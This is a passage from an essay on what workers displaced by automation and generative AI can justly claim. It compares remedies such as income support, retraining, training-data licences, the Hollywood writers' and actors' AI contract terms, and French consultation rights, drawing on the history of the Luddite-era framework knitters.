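Gheaus and Herzog reply that labour markets are not neutral either, because their rules suit people who have nobody to look after at home and who care mainly about money. This is probably true, but it does not refute Arneson's objection, because they themselves say that neutrality depends on the reasons behind a rule, not on whom it benefits. They concede that a perfectly neutral state seems unable to correct the injustice they describe. Instead they accept a mild form of perfectionism, on which the four goods of work really improve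 the lives of people who want them. The state would give everyone a sufficient opportunity to have these goods, but nobody would have to take it.

Arneson has since changed his mind and thinks that justice can require meaningful work for everyone. His reasons concern the position of unskilled workers. If those reasons are good, the state should help people such as cleaners and warehouse packers, who never had a craft to lose, before it helps translators.

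Libertarians object that people can already choose work they value. Someone who values good company at work can take a friendlier job for less pay, and Adam Smith thought that attractive jobs paid less for this reason. Gheaus and Herzog answer that the worst-paid jobs are often also the least attractive, and that a person with a family and a mortgage cannot easily leave. They add that a job may change in the middle of a career, when leaving is hardest. Automation has changed the job of the translator in this way, from translating texts to approving drafts.

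A strictly neutral state could still give people more free time, which is useful whatever they care about. Gheaus and Herzog suggest longer holidays and shorter working weeks. A programmer who loves the craft could spend the extra day writing code by hand, and her colleague could go fishing.

### Five claims of different strength

Workers could ask for much less than the power to stop a machine.

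| Claim | Best argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Workers have to live with the change and know the job | An employer can listen and then ignore them |
| To have time to adjust | People trained in good faith and cannot change course quickly | Delay costs buyers money |
| To be compensated | Those who gain can afford to pay | Other people lose their jobs without a machine and get nothing |
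| To have a practice kept alive | Others may want to learn it or come to need it | The state would be favouring one kind of life |
| To veto a machine | Workers may have no other way to protect the craft | Everyone else loses the benefit |

The claim to be consulted is the easiest to justify, because it costs buyers almost nothing and requires no official view about which work is good. A programmer who never asked travel agents what they thought can admit that somebody should have. The argument from exclusion affects only who should be consulted. If an employer had consulted the apprenticed knitters but not the women who made cut-ups, the better-placed workers would have spoken for everyone.

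Workers' reliance on their craft and the difficulty of changing jobs both support giving them time to adjust. *On taking developments in software engineering personally* (Lee, 2026) describes how Apple's introduction of the programming language Swift in 2014 undercut Lee's expertise in an older one, Objective-C. He stopped working for a year, took four years to engage with Apple developers again and needed eight to feel comfortable using Swift. He was also burnt out and depressed at the time, so the new language cannot explain the whole delay, and he calls his own reaction unhealthy. No employer could reasonably wait eight years. In the bridge example, delaying the opening by a year would cost travellers £10,000, while paying the ferrymen for that year would cost £1,000. Giving early notice would cost even less, because a bridge takes years to build anyway.

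The case for compensation depends on who gains and on how much the worker had reason to rely on her trade. It is stronger for the knitter, whose apprenticeship was required by law, than for the programmer. But a bookseller whose customers move to a better shop may be just as badly off as a translator replaced by a machine, and it would be strange to help only the translator. This is a reason to support everyone who loses a livelihood, whatever the cause. Such support can pay for retraining or free time.

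A worker has a weaker claim to have her craft kept alive, because others can keep it going without her and she can often practise it on her own. In *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code* (2026), a programmer compares coding by hand with knitting and crochet. The programmer could buy a scarf cheaply but wants to make one. Someone with this attitude needs spare time more than public money. A hospital has good reason to pay people to stay in practice where a machine's mistakes are dangerous, as in planning radiation treatment, but it owes this to the patients rather than to the workers.

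A veto is the hardest claim to defend. It would have let twenty ferrymen keep 10,000 travellers off the bridge, and it would let established programmers decide whether the choir secretary may have her planner. The reliance argument doesn't justify a veto, since compensation could meet it at a much lower cost. Danger to the public can justify a ban, but a regulator can impose one even if the workers like the machine. Members of a co-operative can refuse a machine without making any claim on outsiders, because they own the firm and bear the cost themselves. *The loom-maker's luddism* recommends co-operatives, but predicts that those which mechanise will do better than the rest. A co-operative of hand translators could therefore keep its veto only as long as enough customers were willing to pay its prices.

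## What remedies for AI at work protect

Most remedies meet only part of a worker's claim, even when the claim is good. We can compare them by which of five things they protect: workers' income, their use of a skill, their control over the work, the respect they receive, and the worth of things made by people.

### Gravener Henson's bill

The framework knitters tried to protect most of these with one law. Henson, who had signed the resolutions of February 1812 as secretary, lobbied Parliament for a bill to prevent "Frauds and Abuses" in the trade and in the payment of its workers. Lord Lauderdale, who opposed the bill, described two parts of it in a debate reproduced in Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012). One part regulated bargains between masters and workmen. The other banned an article as badly made, although it sold well at home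 and abroad. The article was probably one of the cheap lace nets that the knitters' deputies had asked Parliament to ban.

A Commons committee had already changed its mind about several of the bill's clauses after hearing the Nottingham hosiers, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012). Its first report had relied almost entirely on the knitters' evidence. The committee still accepted that workmen suffered from various deductions, but thought that laws alone could not stop them and that trade should "find its own level". It advised the Commons to drop certain clauses on hosiery, keep rules on the quality of lace, and let the law expire early in 1815 unless Parliament renewed it.

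On 24 July the Lords postponed the bill for three months, which killed it. All four peers who spoke opposed it. Lauderdale argued that masters would dismiss workmen in slack times rather than pay them a minimum wage. He also compared the ban to outlawing worsted stockings so that everyone would have to wear silk. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, said that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery.

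Lauderdale's comparison is a fair objection to a ban, but it doesn't address the complaint about fraud, since buyers can tell worsted from silk. When another bill came before the Commons in 1819, a member named Hume suggested that the law require better hosiery to be marked, rather than banning the cheap kind. He objected that a ban would put more than 3,000 people out of work, as Hansard's *Frame-Work Knitters Bill* records.

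Henson also formed a union in 1812, which demanded minimum rates and threatened strikes against employers who refused to pay them. Knitting Together's *Union Society of Framework Knitters* calls it one of the most successful early unions. Parliament acted against payment in goods with the Truck Act of 1831. Some masters got round it by having a wife or son own the shop where their workers ran up debts, but a Leicester society brought twenty cases between 1844 and 1846 and won all but one, according to British History Online. The knitters had kept a legal claim to be paid in coin, but apprenticeship, which had made them craftsmen, was practically extinct in the town's hosiery trade by 1840.

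### Income support and retraining

Income support can replace lost wages, and it may also help people keep up a skill. In 2022 the Irish government began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years. It chose them by lottery, so researchers could compare them with applicants who missed out. Those who received the money spent more time on their creative work.

But they were already committed to an art, and other people may use the money differently. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 1,000 Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, and leisure increased more than any other use of their time. The money did not lead them to better jobs. That finding bears on the common assumption that a financial cushion would let a translator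 who now approves a machine's drafts hold out for more interesting work.

Retraining gives a worker a new skill to use in place of the old one. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) examines an American programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Because some officials approved applications more readily than others, Hyman could compare similar people who did and did not get help. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly advantage had faded by the end. Retraining also preserves a person's chance to be good at something, but a translator who becomes a nurse still loses the work of translating.

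### Payment for training data

Authors have won money from AI companies through copyright claims. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies it had downloaded. The settlement paid for past copying done without authors' permission. Licensing can let authors decide in advance. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on their work for three years, and they could refuse.

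A licence gives an author control over the use of books she has already written, but not over how she works now. It does not require anyone to commission her next book, and it could even make a commission less likely if her book helps to train a model that publishers then use instead of her. One author's refusal would make almost no difference to such a model. A collective licence might protect more than income, because a large group could bargain for terms such as a ban on imitating its members' styles.

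Many creative workers do not own the copyright in what they make. A Hollywood studio usually owns the scripts it commissions, so it can license them without asking the writers. The writers' union therefore has to negotiate for rights that a novelist may already have.

### What Hollywood writers won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. According to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), writers feared that studios would generate a first draft and hire a writer only to revise it, for much less money. This had already happened to translators who correct machine drafts.

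The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract prevents companies from using an AI draft to reduce a writer's fee. According to the guild's summary, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the contract says that AI is not a writer and cannot produce "literary material". If a company gives a writer an unpublished AI screenplay, it must pay her as the first writer. It must also tell her that AI produced the material, and the draft cannot count against her when the guild determines credits. She may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require her to.

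Under these terms, a studio no longer saves money by calling a writer's work a revision. It still doesn't have to hire a writer, and it can hand the one it hires a generated draft. She could get the full fee and full credit, yet spend months reacting to a plot she would never have chosen. The terms therefore protect her income and reputation better than they protect her practice of inventing stories.

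The 2023 contract did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned, Fortune (2023) reported. The 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, adds a duty to notify the guild when a company licenses scripts, for payment, to an unaffiliated firm that will train a "public-facing commercially available" system to create new outputs (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

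Those conditions leave large gaps. The clause does not require a studio to notify the guild if it trains a private model on its own scripts, licenses them to a sister company or gives them away. Even when the clause applies, the guild cannot veto the licence, and writers have no guaranteed share of the money. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* fairly described licensing as "slightly more onerous" for the studios. The guild has kept its right to argue that such training is illegal. In October 2026 its western branch joined other unions in supporting The New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

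### What Hollywood actors won

Actors face two kinds of AI substitute. A digital replica reproduces a particular performer, while a "synthetic" is a generated character that looks human but is not recognisable as any real person. The AI actress Tilly Norwood is a synthetic. In June 2026, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA approved a four-year contract that covers both, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

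The rules on replicas are detailed, as Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) shows:

- If a producer uses a replica that already exists, such as one the actor made, he must pay at least a day performer's rate, and residuals where a live performance would have earned them. The previous contract already required consent, but set no minimum fee.
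- For films and programmes that begin shooting from July 2027, a producer needs the actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.
- During a strike, a producer may not use a replica where he would need consent and the actor could have refused to work.
- A producer must have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan an actor, but does not have to volunteer what it is.

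An actor who licenses a digital replica of herself is close to the situation in the compensation test. She can earn a day's pay, and perhaps residuals, without acting. She has some control because she can refuse consent for a role. But if producers hired only her replica, she would still earn money from her face and voice but have no chance to use her skill.

For synthetics, producers accepted "a principle strongly favoring human performances" and stated that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". A producer who wants to do so must notify the union and bargain, and if the producer breaks these rules, the union can seek damages greater than a human actor's pay. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the contract does not define "significant additional value" and that the studios rejected the "Tilly tax", which would have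 required paying into a fund the amount an actor would have earned.

The tax would have removed the saving on wages but let any producer who paid it use a synthetic performer. Under the agreed rule, producers must justify leaving out a human performer, which does more for acting than the tax would have. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could deter producers with tight schedules. But an arbitrator will have to decide what counts as value, and might accept a large saving or a novel look.

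A digital replica may count as human performance for this purpose, so a producer must show that the synthetic adds value compared with a replica as well as with a live actor. Counting replicas this way makes synthetics harder to justify, but it is another weakness because a producer could honour the principle favouring human performances by using a replica on a day when nobody acted.

### A say before the software arrives

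French law requires larger employers to consult an elected staff committee before introducing new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, heard a case against a company that had asked its committee about several AI tools but started a pilot before the committee gave its opinion. The company argued that it was only testing the tools. The court found that employees were already using them, so the pilot counted as introducing them, and it suspended the tools until the consultation was over.

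The committee won time and a hearing. A French employer must wait for the committee's opinion but can then reject it. The employees might have persuaded the company to keep some tasks free of AI, or the company might have gone ahead as planned. Either way, they could ask questions before their jobs had been reorganised around the software, when changes were still easy to make.

Hollywood writers have a weaker right. If their guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss the company's use and "intended use" of generative AI. The talks can be confidential, and the clause does not require a company to wait for them before it starts using a tool.

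### The remedies compared

The entries below assume that employers obey the rules. "Partly" means that a remedy protects some workers or some aspects of the good.

| Remedy | Income | Skill | Control | Respect | Worth of human-made products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henson's bill, before the committee's cuts | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Income support | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
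| Retraining | Partly | A new skill only | No | Partly | No |
| Training-data licence | Partly | No | Over past work only | Partly | No |
| Writers' contract | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Actors' contract | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Right to consultation | No | Perhaps | Partly | Yes | No |

Henson's bill gets "partly" for skill because a ban on bad net would have increased demand for good net, which took more skill to make, but would not have taught anyone to make it. Income support gets "no" for control because it reaches people mainly when they leave a job or lose one. A large enough payment could help someone bargain with her employer, but the American experiment found no sign of better jobs.

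The entry for writers under respect reflects that they keep credit for the script even if a studio starts with a machine's draft. Credit affects both a writer's standing and her next contract. The contract also protects writers' skill indirectly, because a studio that must pay the full fee anyway has less reason to begin with a generated draft.

A right to consultation protects respect in the form of decent treatment, because employees hear what is planned and can respond, but it cannot make anyone admire their work. The actors' contract is the only modern remedy in the table with an entry for the worth of what people make, because it treats a human performance as preferable by default. Human-authorship certificates also address this worth, and STOC's author videos let mathematicians earn respect for understanding a proof.

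No remedy in the table gets a plain "yes" for skill, control or the worth of human-made products. Lawyers can write a contract about fees, credits and notice more easily than one that guarantees a writer interesting decisions. A union could still try, for example by requiring that a person write the outline before anyone generates a scene with AI.

### What creative workers ask for

In 2025 Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain, along with 74 other people in publishing. Of the novelists, 39% said that generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future.

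Among all respondents, 86% preferred a system in which AI companies had to get permission before using a book. Among novelists, 93% said they would probably or definitely opt out if the government instead let companies use any book whose author had not objected. Almost half wanted a writers' union or similar body to handle licences collectively. The preferred system also included payment, so the 86% figure does not measure how many would still insist on permission if payment were guaranteed. The opt-out answers are better evidence that consent matters apart from payment, although some novelists may have hoped to negotiate a fee later.

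The answers most relevant to skill were about the writing itself. 97% of novelists were "extremely negative" about AI writing a whole novel, and 87% about it writing short passages. Only 43% were extremely negative about using it to edit, and a third already used AI somewhere in their work, mostly for tasks such as finding information. Novelists evidently distinguish between parts of the job, as did the nurse who valued interpreting tests more than recording them. The figures do not show why. A novelist may refuse a generated chapter because she enjoys writing, because she would no longer feel like the author, or because she expects the chapter to be bad.

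For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about their own tasks. Workers favoured automating 46% of tasks across all the occupations studied, but only 17% in arts, design and media. The researchers asked them to consider both their enjoyment of a task and their worries about losing their jobs, so this reluctance was not simply about craft.

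Identity is harder to measure with such figures. Just over half of Collett's novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, but that prediction doesn't show how they see themselves. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld came closer by asking professional writers whether they saw AI as a rival or a collaborator. A licence would suit a novelist who wants to be asked for permission and paid a fee, but it would not help a writer who worries that she no longer does the part of the job she cares about.

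### The case for dealing with income first

Very poor workers need money before they need more satisfying work. In 1847 Leicester's poor relief authorities published the earnings of 500 framework knitters. Together the knitters had earned £194 in a week, and employers had deducted £77 for frame rent and other charges, leaving an average of 4s. 8d. each. One witness said that knitters worked two full days just to cover the charges.

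Income is also easier to measure than respect or control, though it can be disputed too. When a government commissioner investigated the trade in the 1840s, the Leicester workers' evidence suggested that 73% of them took home less than 10 shillings a week, while their masters' figures put the share at 45%. A list of actual payments can settle such a disagreement, but no similar record could establish how much control a knitter had lost.

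Creative workers' unions often put money first. In its summary of the 2026 contract, the WGA (2026) calls its health fund "a key focus" of the negotiations. Its members gained a projected $321 million in extra contributions to the fund, including $25 million moved from a fund for parental leave. The summary's section on AI is two sentences long. A writer who loses health insurance may have to leave the profession, where rules about AI drafts can no longer help her. Money can also support a craft directly, as the Irish artists show.

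This is a good argument for protecting income first when a government or union cannot do everything at once. It is a weaker argument for postponing the other remedies, because some of them cost little. A company can consult its translators before it buys a system, whether or not the state provides an income for people who later lose their jobs.

Some losses are also harder to reverse than lost pay. A government that fails to support a translator this year can pay her what it owes next year. But if a trade stops training beginners, money can revive it only while people can still teach it.
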